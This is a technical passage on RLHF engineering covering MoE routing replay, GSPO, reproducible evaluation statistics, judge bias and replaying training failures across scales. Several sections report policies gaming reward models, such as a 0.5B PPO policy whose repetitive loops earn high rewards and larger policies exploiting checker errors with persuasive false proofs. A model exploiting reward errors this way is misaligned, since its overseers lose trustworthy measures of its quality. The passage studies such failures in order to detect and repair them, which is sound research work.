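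*Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (Ma, Zhang et al., 2025) compared the routing in the inference engine and the trainer on Qwen3-30B-A3B's answers to 2,048 mathematics problems. About 10% of individual routing decisions differed. Since each token passes through many layers, 94% of tokens took a different route in at least one layer. The KL divergence between the two programs was 0.0015 nats per token, compared with 0.0006 for a dense 8B model, and tokens whose probabilities differed by more than a factor of two were about ten times as common as in the dense model.

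Routing replay addresses this by recording the engine's choice of experts and making the trainer use the same ones. The trainer still computes how much weight each chosen expert gets, so the router continues to learn. Ma and colleagues found that replay halved the KL divergence to 0.00075, close to the dense model's level, and slowed training by about 3%. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) distinguishes this method from an older version that replays the trainer's own earlier routing. The older version reduces the effect of outdated weights but not the disagreement between engine and trainer.

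Routing is probably only one cause of the larger mismatch. Yu and colleagues measured how often the two programs' log-probabilities for a candidate token differed by more than 0.5. This happened for 0.003% of candidates in a dense model and 9.9% in an MoE model. At positions where both programs used the same experts in every layer, the MoE figure was still 4.5%. Different routing of earlier tokens may explain some of these remaining differences.

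Developers disagree on whether replay is necessary. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) calls it the most important MoE-specific change for stability. In *Relax* (2026), it reduced the mismatch by about 38% on Qwen3-30B-A3B, but the reward followed the same curve with or without it. *Miles v0.1* turns it on in several MoE recipes but leaves it off in its main GLM-5.2 run. A smaller mismatch is therefore weak evidence that a run will improve.

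Replay also adds data that the software has to store and align correctly. For a model with 48 layers and 8 experts per token, the routing record of a 20,000-token response takes about 31 MB, and a batch of 512 such responses takes 16 GB. If the record is off by one token, the trainer will use the wrong experts without raising an error. A dense 0.5B model has no router, so it can't be used to test any of this, and a team planning a large MoE run needs a small or compressed MoE model for these tests.

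GSPO (group sequence policy optimization) takes a different approach. It replaces the importance ratio of each token with a single ratio for the whole response, the geometric mean of the token ratios:

$$s = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{T}\rho_t\right)^{1/T}$$

If one token in a 1,000-token response has a ratio of 5 and the rest have a ratio of 1, $s$ is 1.0016, so a single changed route has little effect on it. The averaging also makes ordinary policy changes look small, so GSPO needs a much narrower clip range than 0.2. GSPO reduces the effect of outlier tokens, but it doesn't correct for the engine's probabilities because it never uses them.

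Ma and colleagues found that GRPO collapsed at step 120 on a fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B, with a best average score of 48.8, while GSPO reached 66.8 without collapsing. Results on other models are less consistent. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics tests in a comparison by Yu and colleagues, who ran three seeds per method. IcePop ignores tokens whose ratio falls outside a fixed range. CIS, proposed by Yu and colleagues, uses a limit that tightens as the policy becomes more confident in a token.

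| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.9 | 35.2 | 67.8 |
| No correction | 31.0 | 35.8 | 68.3 |
| FP16 | 31.0 | 36.1 | 68.5 |
| Truncated importance sampling | 31.4 | 36.0 | 69.1 |
| IcePop | 34.2 | 36.7 | 69.0 |
| GSPO | 28.9 | 36.5 | 69.2 |
| CIS | 34.8 | 37.2 | 69.9 |

GSPO came second on the Qwen3 model but left Qwen1.5-MoE no better than before training. On the other two models, all the methods finished within two points of each other, and many of the gaps are no larger than the variation between seeds. The best correction for a small MoE model may therefore not be the best for a large one, even when both run on the same software.

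## Whether the measured improvement is real and repeatable

Two seeds of one method can differ as much as two methods do, so a single before-and-after comparison is weak evidence that PPO improved a model. An evaluation is reproducible if repeating it gives the same result, but a team can repeat three different things:

| What the team repeats | What it keeps the same | What agreement rules out |
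|---|---|---|
| The evaluation of one checkpoint | Weights and judge | A score that depends on sampling or software |
| The training, with a new seed | Data, settings, prompts and judge | A conclusion that depends on one lucky run |
| The judging, with a different judge | Weights and responses | A conclusion that depends on one judge's errors |

A pipeline can pass one of these tests and fail the others. For example, a faulty judge's scores are repeatable if it always gives the same text the same score.

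### A stable PPO run that lost to its starting model

The personal project page *Aligning Qwen2.5-0.5B LLM with RLHF* gives a worked example of a complete pipeline at 0.5B, but a single project is not evidence about 0.5B models in general. The developer trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 preference data with SFT, a reward model and PPO, using LoRA for the SFT and PPO stages. The starting, SFT and PPO models then each answered 2,017 validation prompts, and the reward model scored the answers.

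| Check | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Truncated training responses | Fell from about 38% to under 1% with a longer limit | Passed |
| Reward-model accuracy | 71.62% on 1,917 held-out pairs | Passed, but not on the policy's own responses |
| PPO stability | 397 of 400 updates, with no collapse into empty responses | Passed |
| Best score of the three models | Starting model 48.49%, SFT 23.55%, PPO 23.15%, ties 4.81% | Failed |
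| Heavy repetition | 7.49% of the starting model's responses, 16.11% of PPO's | Failed |
| Agreement of an independent judge | None used | Untested |

The three-way result exaggerates the starting model's lead. If all three models were equally good but the SFT and PPO models wrote nearly identical responses, the starting model would still win about half the prompts, and the other two would share the rest. Comparing the starting model directly with PPO is fairer. PPO scored higher on 785 prompts (38.92%), and the starting model scored higher on at least 978, the number on which it beat both other models. The starting model therefore led by at least 193 prompts, far more than chance would explain.

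PPO's effect on the SFT model is unclear. PPO won 892 of the 2,017 comparisons (44.22%), but the other 1,125 include both losses and ties, so PPO won more often than it lost if more than 233 were ties. On average, SFT lowered the reward by 0.25 points and PPO raised it by 0.03, so the drop came from fine-tuning a model that was already instruction-tuned. The PPO learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-7}$ was very low for LoRA, which may be why the run was stable and changed the scores so little.

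### Why the training reward model can't be the judge

PPO trains the policy to raise the reward model's score, so using that score to measure the improvement is circular. Any reward model error that the policy has learned to exploit counts as a gain. In an audit, the developer found 36 repetitive PPO responses with rewards above 2.0, although the average reward was −3.58. Some of PPO's largest apparent wins were loops, restatements of the prompt or irrelevant text.

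A low score from the training reward model is more informative than a high one, because PPO was trained to raise that score and should do well on it. A low score still doesn't establish what people would prefer, since this reward model also rejected some fairly useful answers. The number of responses with more than a quarter of their four-word sequences repeated is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on the reward model.

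A fairer test needs human raters who don't know which model wrote each answer, or a judge model that wasn't used in training, such as GPT-3.5 in the experiments by Huang and colleagues.

### Settings to hold fixed

The 0.5B project also changed both the token limit and the batch size between two evaluations. It raised the limit from 512 to 1,024 tokens per response, and the share of responses reaching the limit fell from about 30% to between 8% and 12%. The higher limit almost certainly explains that drop. But changing the batch size can also change some responses, so the developer doesn't attribute the change in scores to the token limit.

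A team in this position can cut the saved 1,024-token responses at 512 tokens and score them again, which isolates the effect of the token limit without generating new responses. The limit only determines where generation stops, so the first 512 tokens should be the same under either limit.

| Setting | What to record |
|---|---|
| Prompts | Dataset version and the ID of every prompt |
| Chat template | The exact text around each prompt, including any system message |
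| Sampling | Temperature, top-p, random seed and number of responses |
| Token limit | The limits for prompt and response, and how many responses reach them |
| Batch size | Also the GPU type and the version of the generation software |
| Judge | Exact model version, instructions, sampling settings and order of the responses |
| Ties | What counts as a tie, and whether ties are dropped, split or counted as losses |

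The treatment of ties can reverse a conclusion. With 40 wins, 30 losses and 30 ties, the win rate is 40% if ties count as losses, 55% if each counts as half a win, and 57% if they are excluded. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), a study of online DPO, is a good example to follow when publishing results. It releases its judge prompts, configurations, data splits and seeds, and reports the variance between seeds.

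These settings can matter as much as training does. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, evaluated nine reasoning models of 1.5B and 7B. On AIME'24, a mathematics test with 30 questions, changing only the sampling seed moved scores by up to 15 points, and running the same model on different computing clusters moved them by up to 8 points. Many published gains from reinforcement learning at 1.5B fell within the variation in the starting model's scores, though *Open-Reasoner-Zero* was a consistent exception. A program can check the answers in these tests, so the variation doesn't include any noise from a judge.

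An automated judge can give the same text different scores. *SGDPO* (2025) had GPT judge identical responses twice and found that the results were fairly consistent on one chat test, MT-Bench, but varied much more on another, AlpacaEval 2.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove sampling noise, because this changes the behaviour under test and can increase the variation between questions. Suppose a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1. At zero temperature every chance becomes 0 or 1, which triples the variance between questions. Averaging several sampled answers to each question works better. In the same example, two answers per question cut the variance of the score by a third, and four cut it by half. More answers can never cut it by more than two-thirds, because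 the rest comes from the choice of questions.

### How many comparisons a win rate needs

Small improvements need surprisingly large tests. Suppose a model's true win rate is $p$, and the team wants an 80% chance of distinguishing it from 50% at the usual 5% significance level. The number of untied comparisons it needs is

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5}\right)^2$$

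| True win rate | Untied comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 52% | About 4,900 |
| 55% | About 780 |
| 60% | About 190 |
| 70% | About 50 |

Halving a win rate's distance from 50% roughly quadruples the number of prompts needed to detect it. The 0.5B project's 2,017 prompts were enough to reliably detect a win rate as low as about 53%, if there were no ties. A test with 200 prompts could detect one only as low as about 60%.

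These comparisons are paired, since both models answer the same prompts. Accuracy scores should also be paired, as in the earlier comparison of two reward models, by counting the questions that only one model gets right. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard and found that pairing typically reduced the number of questions needed by a factor of 2.15. Even with pairing, four of the nine neighbouring pairs among the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions, were too close to separate reliably.

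On a small test, an exact calculation is safer than these approximations. If all the disagreements favour the new model, five could happen by chance 6% of the time and six 3% of the time, so significance requires at least six. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) calculates that on a test with 60 tasks, a method that truly fixes 5% of tasks and breaks none would reach significance only 7.9% of the time.

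Related test questions, such as several preference pairs from one prompt, provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. When Miller accounted for questions that shared a passage in DROP, a reading comprehension test, the standard error tripled.

### Why more prompts can't replace more seeds

The seed determines the order of the training data, the starting values of any new weights and, in PPO, the sampled responses. Different seeds therefore produce different models. If a team trains with $S$ seeds and tests every model on the same $n$ prompts, the variance of its average gain is approximately

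$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{train}}^2}{S} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{prompt}}^2}{n}$$

where $\sigma_{\text{train}}$ is the spread of true gains between training runs and $\sigma_{\text{prompt}}$ is the spread between prompts. More prompts reduce only the last term. Suppose $\sigma_{\text{train}}$ is 2 points and $\sigma_{\text{prompt}}$ is 50. With one seed and 2,500 prompts, the standard error is 2.2 points. Quadrupling the prompts reduces it to 2.1, while training three seeds reduces it to 1.5.

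Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a 35B MoE model to reason in Greek and spent weeks interpreting small differences between datasets before testing how much the seed alone changed the results. Three training runs of one configuration, differing only in seed, gave average accuracies of 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. That range was larger than every difference they had been interpreting. In the weakest run, 41% of answers lacked the required final line, compared with 10% and 3% in the others, so part of the drop was probably due to formatting. Detecting a true difference of 3.2 points would have taken about 40 training runs per method.

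Three runs are also too few to estimate the spread well. The estimated standard deviation was 4.4 points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. The experiment used SFT with LoRA, so the figure can't be applied to PPO.

Evidence from preference training is more reassuring. In *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025), an 8B model was trained with SimPO, a relative of DPO that doesn't use a reference model, and the overall ranking of preference-data selection methods was the same across three seeds. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) reran every training stage with three seeds and found that DPO generally made results less sensitive to the seed. It suggests that GRPO adds variation because the policy generates its own training responses, as it also does in PPO.

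How much reinforcement learning results vary between seeds differs widely from study to study. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) used verifiable rewards to train models to write code. Across three seeds, accuracy varied by 0.7 to 1.0 points at 7B and by less than 0.5 at 32B, and its methods ranked the same with every seed. In *Why2Speak* (2026), the measured effect of one reward on the model's behaviour was positive with two seeds and negative with the third. PPO with a learned reward can vary even more. Two of the four 1B runs by Huang and colleagues failed outright.

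Larger models may be steadier. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) found in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* that larger models pretrained with different seeds became more alike late in training, while smaller ones never did. But the 35B Greek model shows that size alone does not make a model steady.

### How a judge's errors affect the result

Random errors by a judge pull every win rate towards 50%. If a judge picks the better response with probability $a$, and its errors don't favour either model, the measured win rate is

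$$p_{\text{measured}} = 0.5 + (2a - 1)(p - 0.5)$$

With a judge that is right 72% of the time, a true win rate of 60% appears as 54.4%. The team needs about 1,000 comparisons instead of 190 to detect it.

Bias is worse than random error because adding prompts doesn't reduce it. If PPO lengthens responses and the judge favours length, a larger test gives a more precise estimate that is still wrong. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found that position bias, a preference for a response because of where it appears, had almost disappeared from the five 2026 language-model judges it tested, but all five still had a verbosity bias. Swapping the order of responses is still sensible, but comparing responses of similar length is now more important.

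A judge may also favour text from its own model. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) explains that this bias is hard to measure because the judge's own text may really be better. Using a judge from a different model family lowers the risk, but agreement between two judges is still limited evidence because they may share errors. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* cites a study of rubric grading in which language models repeated about 96% of another automated judge's most confident errors. At least one check should therefore come from people, or from a program when the answer can be verified automatically.

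### Which benchmarks separate models

A benchmark is useful in development if differences between models are large compared with random changes in one model's score. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, define the two quantities as

$$\text{signal} = \frac{\max_{j,k}|m_j - m_k|}{\bar m}, \qquad \text{noise} = \frac{\mathrm{SD}(\text{last checkpoints of one model})}{\text{their mean}}$$

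where $m_j$ is the score of model $j$ and $\bar m$ is the average over all the models. If similar models score between 30 and 36, and one model's last few checkpoints have a standard deviation of 0.5, the ratio of signal to noise is about 12.

Decision accuracy is how often small pretrained models correctly predict which of two training datasets would be better for a 1B model. Guessing gives 50%. The table shows decision accuracy for 150M models, with the usual score and with bits per byte, which measures how well a model predicts the text of the correct answer.

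| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise ratio at 1B, usual score | Decision accuracy, usual score | Decision accuracy, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy (school science) | 21.0 | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| HellaSwag (likely endings) | 11.8 | 74.3% | 95.3% |
| MMLU | 9.8 | 89.0% | 92.0% |
| MBPP (programming) | 2.0 | 68.3% | 95.3% |
| GSM8K | 1.2 | 46.0% | 76.7% |

Benchmarks with a higher signal-to-noise ratio tended to give better decisions, with a correlation of 0.79. Decisions based on GSM8K accuracy were no better than chance, because models this small can hardly solve its problems. A team that ranks 0.5B policies on a hard mathematics test may likewise be ranking them by noise. The 16 MMLU subjects with the highest ratios gave better decisions than the full set, so a larger test isn't always more reliable.

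Bits per byte is a riskier metric after PPO than in pretraining, where these experiments were run, because PPO moves a policy away from any fixed reference text. Ouyang and colleagues saw loss on held-out examples rise while human ratings improved.

Averaging scores over the last few checkpoints takes little compute and slightly improved decisions. Heineman and colleagues also found that in pretraining, benchmarks with more variation between checkpoints had more variation between seeds. This relationship doesn't hold in PPO if one seed collapses and another does not, because scores will vary little between neighbouring checkpoints of the run that didn't collapse.

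### What changes at 7B to 70B

Repeated training is the first check to become expensive as models grow. If cost is proportional to parameters, three extra 0.5B runs cost about 2% of one 70B run, while three extra 70B runs quadruple the training cost. *SHARD* (2026) used much smaller models, but retraining with several seeds was still unaffordable, so it instead sampled five sets of responses from each of two trained models. The paper acknowledges that this measures sampling variation and can't replace new training runs. A team with one 70B run can train two or three seeds at 7B, each for about a tenth of the cost, and use the spread in their results as a rough minimum for the uncertainty of the 70B result.

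Easy tests also stop separating large models. A model that scores 97% on 500 questions makes 15 errors. If PPO fixes a third of them and breaks nothing, only five answers change, and an exact test needs at least six to show a significant difference. At 50% accuracy, fixing a third of the errors would change 83 answers. The large model therefore needs a test set with harder questions than the one that worked at 0.5B.

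A judge that is far stronger than a 0.5B policy may be weaker than a 70B one, so the team has to test the judge again on the large policy's responses, as it would a reward model. The team can also insert known mistakes into those responses, such as a reversed sign in a derivation, and measure how often the judge detects them.

Automatic audits also become less useful, because a 70B policy's errors are likely to be more fluent. Even in the 0.5B project, the developer found fabricated citations and incorrect scientific procedures only by inspecting responses. If an expert spends 20 minutes on each pair, the 780 comparisons needed to distinguish 55% from 50% take 260 hours.

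## Replaying failures at a smaller or larger scale

An error that takes an expert 20 minutes to find is worth saving, because the team can test later models for it with little effort. Replay means repeating part of a failed run from saved records while changing one thing. In prompt replay, a new checkpoint answers the prompts on which an old one failed. In response replay, a new reward model scores bad responses from an earlier run. In step replay, the trainer repeats a single update from the run's saved state.

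| Form | What to save | What to change | Cause it can isolate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt replay | Prompt with its exact template, sampling settings, token limit, random seed, software versions | Policy checkpoint | A fault in the policy's weights |
| Response replay | Prompt and response as token IDs, original reward, reward-model version and score scaling | Reward model | A reward-model error, since the text stays the same |
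| Step replay | Full batch with rewards and both programs' token probabilities, weights and optimizer state of policy and critic, random-number state, software versions | One machine, number format or piece of code | A coding, numerical or hardware fault |

Prompt replay needs many samples per prompt because a new checkpoint gives tokens different probabilities, so the old random seed won't reproduce the old text. If a failure occurs in 7% of responses to a prompt, ten samples will miss it 48% of the time, and the team needs 42 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

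A replayed response should first be scored with the original reward model. If the new score differs from the logged one by more than rounding error, the likely cause is the scoring software. Once the two scores agree, scoring the response with a different reward model can show whether the original one scored the text incorrectly.

Step replay is the most demanding form, because two runs of the same step are comparable only if they use the same random numbers and add numbers in the same order. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes achieving this on a single machine by fixing the data for each step, switching off certain attention optimizations, and preventing the GPU library from choosing algorithms. *SCOUT* (2026), a system for finding faulty machines during pretraining, sends copies of the same inputs, random-number state and weights to several GPUs between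 training steps and compares their results. If one GPU's result differs, its hardware may be faulty, but if all of them produce the same wrong result, the fault is probably in the code or the data.

The record needs token probabilities from both the generation engine and the trainer to show any mismatch between them. The team can also use the saved tokens to check whether an update had the intended effect. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* reports that, over a 1.7B model's first ten steps with an ordinary engine, 17.3% of tokens changed probability in the wrong direction for their advantage. None did with an engine that matched the trainer exactly. For an MoE model, the record should also include the engine's choice of experts, which routing replay uses to stabilize training.

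At 14 bytes per parameter for weights and optimizer state, a saved policy and critic take 14 GB at 0.5B and almost 2 TB at 70B. Frequent saving is still practical. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports saving a checkpoint at every step with less than 0.9% overhead, by copying data while the network is idle. A team can keep only the last few states unless something fails.

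### A repetitive answer with a high reward

The 0.5B project found 36 repetitive answers with high rewards. Suppose someone asks a 0.5B policy how to remove rust from a pan, and it writes "Scrub the pan with salt" forty times. The 0.5B reward model scores this answer at 2.4 and the SFT model's ordinary answer at −1.0. The ordinary answer's margin is −3.4, so the reward model gives it only a 3% probability of being better.

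The team saves both answers and scores them with a 7B reward model, which gives the repetitive answer 1.7 and the ordinary one 0.9. The margin is now −0.8, which corresponds to a 31% probability that the ordinary answer is preferred. The larger model still ranks the two answers in the wrong order, but by a smaller margin. After a person confirms that the ordinary answer is better, the team adds the pair to the 7B model's training data, with the repetitive answer as the rejected response.

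Such a pair is a hard negative, meaning that its rejected response is one the reward model finds difficult to reject. Hard negatives have more influence on training because of the shape of the loss. For a margin $m$, the strength with which one pair pushes the margin up is

$$-\frac{dL}{dm} = 1 - \sigma(m)$$

This is 0.69 at a margin of −0.8. If the 7B model had already preferred the ordinary answer by 1.8 points, it would have been 0.14, and training on the pair would have changed the model little.

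*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) tested a systematic version of this method. Its attack searched for responses that one reward model scored above the SFT model's answer but on which two reward models disagreed strongly, a sign that the responses were unusual and probably bad. The researchers added about 1,000 of these as rejected responses, trained a new reward model from scratch, and attacked that model. After two rounds, the attack no longer succeeded. This is good evidence that the final model resists this attack, but a different attack or a long PPO run might expose other weaknesses.

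A reward model can also overfit to the stored failures. If it learns to penalize any answer that mentions scrubbing and salt, it will pass a replay of the stored set but still reward a loop about something else. It may also learn to penalize all repetition, even where it belongs, as in the chorus of a song. The test set should therefore include legitimate repetition and failures not used in training.

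The team should split the failures into training and held-out sets by prompt and type, since two loops from the same prompt are nearly the same example. Even if the new reward model handles all of 12 independent held-out failures correctly, its true error rate on such failures could be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. With 36 failures, the limit is 8%. Fresh failures are a better test, because training against the new reward model pushes the policy toward the mistakes that remain. Searching that policy's responses for new high-scoring loops tests whether the repair worked beyond the examples that prompted it.

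### A smaller copy of an MoE model

Replay is most useful when a team can reproduce a large run's failure in a small run and study it there. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MoE Proxy Models for Low-Cost Failure Reproduction and Diagnosis*, tried this for reinforcement learning on Huawei's Ascend accelerators (NPUs). They made the proxy by deleting most of the target model's experts and leaving its other parts unchanged.

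They began by sorting the failures they had met in large runs into four groups: inconsistent software or model state, numerical errors, routing errors, and unstable optimization. They concluded that a proxy has to preserve how the router chooses experts, which experts work together, and what inputs each expert receives. Their method for each layer has four steps:

1. Run a calibration set through the target model, recording each token's internal representation and the experts that the router chose for it.
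2. Measure the distance between every two experts in three ways: by their router weights, by how rarely the router picks them together, and by the average input each one receives.
3. Add the three distances, with weights, and group the experts into as many clusters as the proxy will have experts.
4. Keep the most frequently used expert in each cluster, with its original weights and its part of the router.

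The second distance is

$$D_c(i,j) = 1 - \frac{n_{ij}}{\sqrt{n_i\,n_j}}$$

where $n_i$ is the number of tokens sent to expert $i$ and $n_{ij}$ is the number sent to both. If one expert receives 400 tokens, another receives 100, and the router sends all of those 100 to both, the distance is 0.5. The method doesn't average experts or retrain the proxy.

| Model | Experts per layer | NPUs | Time per step | NPU-hours per step |
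|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, original | 128 | 16 | 128.9 seconds | 0.573 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, proxy | 48 | 8 | 114.8 seconds | 0.255 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, original | 256 | 512 | 50 minutes | 426.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, proxy | 16 | 64 | 12 minutes | 12.8 |

The DeepSeek proxy cut the cost per step by a factor of 33. The Qwen proxy cut it by about 55%, mostly because it needed half as many NPUs. The Qwen proxy still sends each token through eight experts, so pruning reduces memory use more than computation.

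The proxies lost much of their ability on GSM8K. Qwen's accuracy fell from 93.5% to 86.0% with 64 experts and to 48.0% with 48. The DeepSeek proxy scored 58.5%, compared with 95.0% for the original and 3.0% for a proxy with randomly chosen experts. This kind of test requires a proxy that can answer some prompts correctly. At a 3% success rate with eight responses per prompt, all eight would fail 78% of the time, and GRPO would learn nothing from those prompts even if the software were correct.

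Wang, Zhou and colleagues then introduced two faults on purpose. They counted a fault as reproduced if the proxy showed the same kind of anomaly as the original, in the same direction and with a similar trend over time.

The first fault lowered the precision of a scaling factor that the generation engine used to compute token probabilities. In both the original Qwen model and its 48-expert proxy, the difference between the engine's and trainer's log-probabilities shifted and KL divergence rose. The second fault switched off policy updates while the rest of the pipeline kept running, and the reward stopped improving normally in both models. For both faults, the effects differed in size between the proxy and the original, so a team couldn't use the proxy to estimate how much damage a fault would do at full scale.

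These are easy tests. Switching off updates prevents learning in any model, including a dense 0.5B one, so the second result is weak evidence for the pruning method. A simpler proxy, which kept the most frequently used experts, also reproduced the precision fault. The full method's advantage was in accuracy, although a proxy made by merging experts could not train stably. The experiments did not test checkpoint errors, synchronization errors or routing errors, even though the method focuses on routing. They used GRPO on school mathematics, so they provide no evidence about a critic or a learned reward model. The 33-fold saving came from DeepSeek-V3.2, but the precision fault was tested on Qwen, where the saving was much smaller.

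### Raising the learning rate to imitate a larger model

Deleting experts doesn't help with a dense 70B model. In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023) instead reproduced large-model failures in small models by raising the learning rate during pretraining.

One of these failures occurs in attention, the mechanism that sets how much each token draws on earlier tokens. The model computes a score for each pair of tokens, called an attention logit, and turns the scores into shares. Logits of 2 and 0 give shares of 88% and 12%, but with logits of 20 and 0, the second token's share is about two billionths. As logits grow, nearly all the attention goes to one token and training can diverge, as other researchers had seen in a 22B vision model. In the second failure, the output logits, which determine the next token's probabilities,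 drift towards very negative values late in training. Wortsman and colleagues produced this drift in a model with only 2.4 million parameters at a learning rate of 0.1.

The same remedies worked as in large models, which is strong evidence that these were the same failures. Normalizing the vectors that produce the attention logits stopped the first failure, and a small penalty on the output logits stopped the second. Wortsman and colleagues also predicted that, without the normalization, a 4.8B model would diverge at a learning rate of 0.01. The trend across smaller models suggested that its largest attention logit would exceed 10,000, and every earlier run above that level had diverged. They trained the model, and it diverged. In a 10-million-parameter model, forcing the attention logits up to 10,000 made the predictions worse than those of a model that sees only the previous token.

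The study left out sudden loss spikes, and its method is harder to use for PPO than for pretraining. Pretraining data stay the same when the learning rate changes, but a PPO policy generates its own training data. A small PPO run at a high learning rate may therefore collapse because the policy has moved too far in one update, and its reward can fall just as it would in a large run with an unrelated failure. Wortsman and colleagues also tested much higher learning rates (0.0003 to 0.3) than PPO often uses (about 0.000001), so very large attention logits in a PPO run are more likely to be left over from pretraining.

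In the closest parallel from reinforcement learning, *Beyond Precision*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with verifiable mathematical rewards. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, validation accuracy collapsed at around step 300, just as the training-inference mismatch surged. At $10^{-7}$, the mismatch stayed under control. The learning rate can therefore trigger or delay this failure, but the experiment compared two rates at one model size, so it doesn't show that a high rate makes a small model behave like a large one.

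Response length may be equally useful to change in a replay. In the same runs, average length roughly tripled within a few steps, long before the collapse. Zhang and colleagues prove that the update error caused by mismatch is at most proportional to the square of the length, so tripling the length raises this upper bound ninefold. For either setting, a matching reward curve is weak evidence that the small run has the same fault as the large one. The evidence is stronger if the same signals change first and the same remedy works in both runs.

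### Which failures a small replay can show

| Failure | Can a small replay show it? | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong mask, sign or reward position | Yes | The same code |
| Error in splitting the model across GPUs | Usually | Several GPUs and the production settings |
| Numerical mismatch, dense model | Yes | The production engine and full-length responses |
| Numerical mismatch from expert routing | Only in an MoE model | The same routing method |
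| Running out of memory | No | A calculation or a trial at full size |
| Invalid memory access | Sometimes | The same sequence lengths and layer shapes |
| Communication hang | Rarely | The original machines and timing |
| Corrupt hardware | Only on the faulty machine, or by imitation | Deterministic calculations |
| Exploit that needs a capable policy | Not by prompt replay | Saved responses from the large policy |

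Coding errors are the best candidates for replay at another scale, because a wrong formula is wrong at every size. *TTrace* (2025) compares one training step of a parallel run with the same step on a single device. To separate bugs from rounding, it first repeats the single-device run with tiny random changes to the inputs and measures how much the intermediate results change. Differences well above that level suggest a bug. Wan and colleagues warn that small tests that don't imitate production conditions miss some code errors. When a tolerance might hide a fault, *Plumbline* (2026) recommends putting a known fault into a copy of the input and accepting the check only if it catches that fault.

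Numerical mismatch is also a good candidate for replay at a smaller scale, since it has caused models as small as 1.5B to collapse, but the replay needs full-length responses. A dense model is a poor substitute for an MoE model. Yu and colleagues expect corrections for the mismatch to matter less in dense models, though they trained only MoE models.

Memory and communication faults generally depend on the size of the job. A 0.5B model won't run out of memory where a 70B model does. An invalid memory access may not depend on size, because it can come from code that mishandles responses of varying length. Wan and colleagues studied one month of ByteDance's large training jobs and traced 41 of 62 invalid memory accesses to user code and the other 21 to infrastructure. Infrastructure also caused 21 of 26 hangs, and a smaller job on other machines would be unlikely to reproduce those.

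Replaying recorded communication can reproduce part of such a failure on one GPU. Wang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *A Distributed View from a Single GPU*, built RankLens, which runs one process of a distributed job and supplies the messages that the other processes sent in the original run. In a test with 577 parameters, they corrupted a gradient on one GPU and recorded what a second GPU received. Replaying the second GPU's step reproduced the invalid value in exactly the right place, but couldn't show why the first GPU had sent it. RankLens also overestimated how much a scheduling change would reduce step time (23.6% predicted, 14.8% actual), probably because it doesn't fully capture competition between calculation and communication.

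A hardware fault is tied to a particular machine, so the failure it causes usually stops when the job moves to other machines. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* attributes 78% of interruptions in a run on 32,000 GPUs to hardware, and *SIGMA* (2025) describes a case where a single faulty node caused an invalid loss on 2,048 accelerators. An RLHF run on about a hundred GPUs would have far fewer such faults.

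To find the faulty machine, Wan and colleagues replay a model with fewer layers on small groups of machines, splitting each copy of the model the same way as before. With 24 machines numbered from 0, they might first test six groups of four consecutive machines, then regroup the machines by the remainder when their number is divided by six. If the group 12–15 fails and so does the group 1, 7, 13 and 19, the faulty machine is 13, the only one in both groups. Only 1.23% of failures in their largest jobs needed this procedure.

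Engineers can also simulate hardware faults in a small model. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) simulated permanent GPU faults while pretraining GPT-2 Small. Rare errors caused brief loss spikes, and frequent ones made training diverge. Attention logits can help engineers tell a hardware fault from the instability that Wortsman and colleagues studied. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026), some injected faults made the largest attention logit jump, whereas it normally changes smoothly from step to step.

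Exploits that need a capable policy are the hardest to reproduce with a small one. A 0.5B policy may never write a persuasive but false proof, even after many replays of the prompt. The same reward model error could be present in both runs but do harm only in the large one. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of 58 studies of training with verifiable rewards, concludes that whether the policy can exploit a checker's error matters more than how often the error occurs. Studies disagree on whether larger policies exploit rewards more, so failing to reproduce an exploit at 0.5B is weak evidence either way.

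Response replay avoids this problem because the small policy doesn't have to write the answer. The team can save the 70B policy's false proof and score it with any reward model, alongside a correct proof of the same statement. The team could also fine-tune the 0.5B policy on a few such responses and then run PPO to test whether the reward model reinforces the exploit, but this wouldn't show whether a 70B policy would discover it unaided.

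## Predicting a large run from a series of smaller ones

A team deciding whether to pay for a 70B run can estimate how good the result will be by training several smaller models, say at 0.5B, 1.5B and 7B, fitting a curve to their results and extending it to 70B. This is a larger-model forecast. A longer-run forecast instead uses the first part of a run to predict the rest of it.

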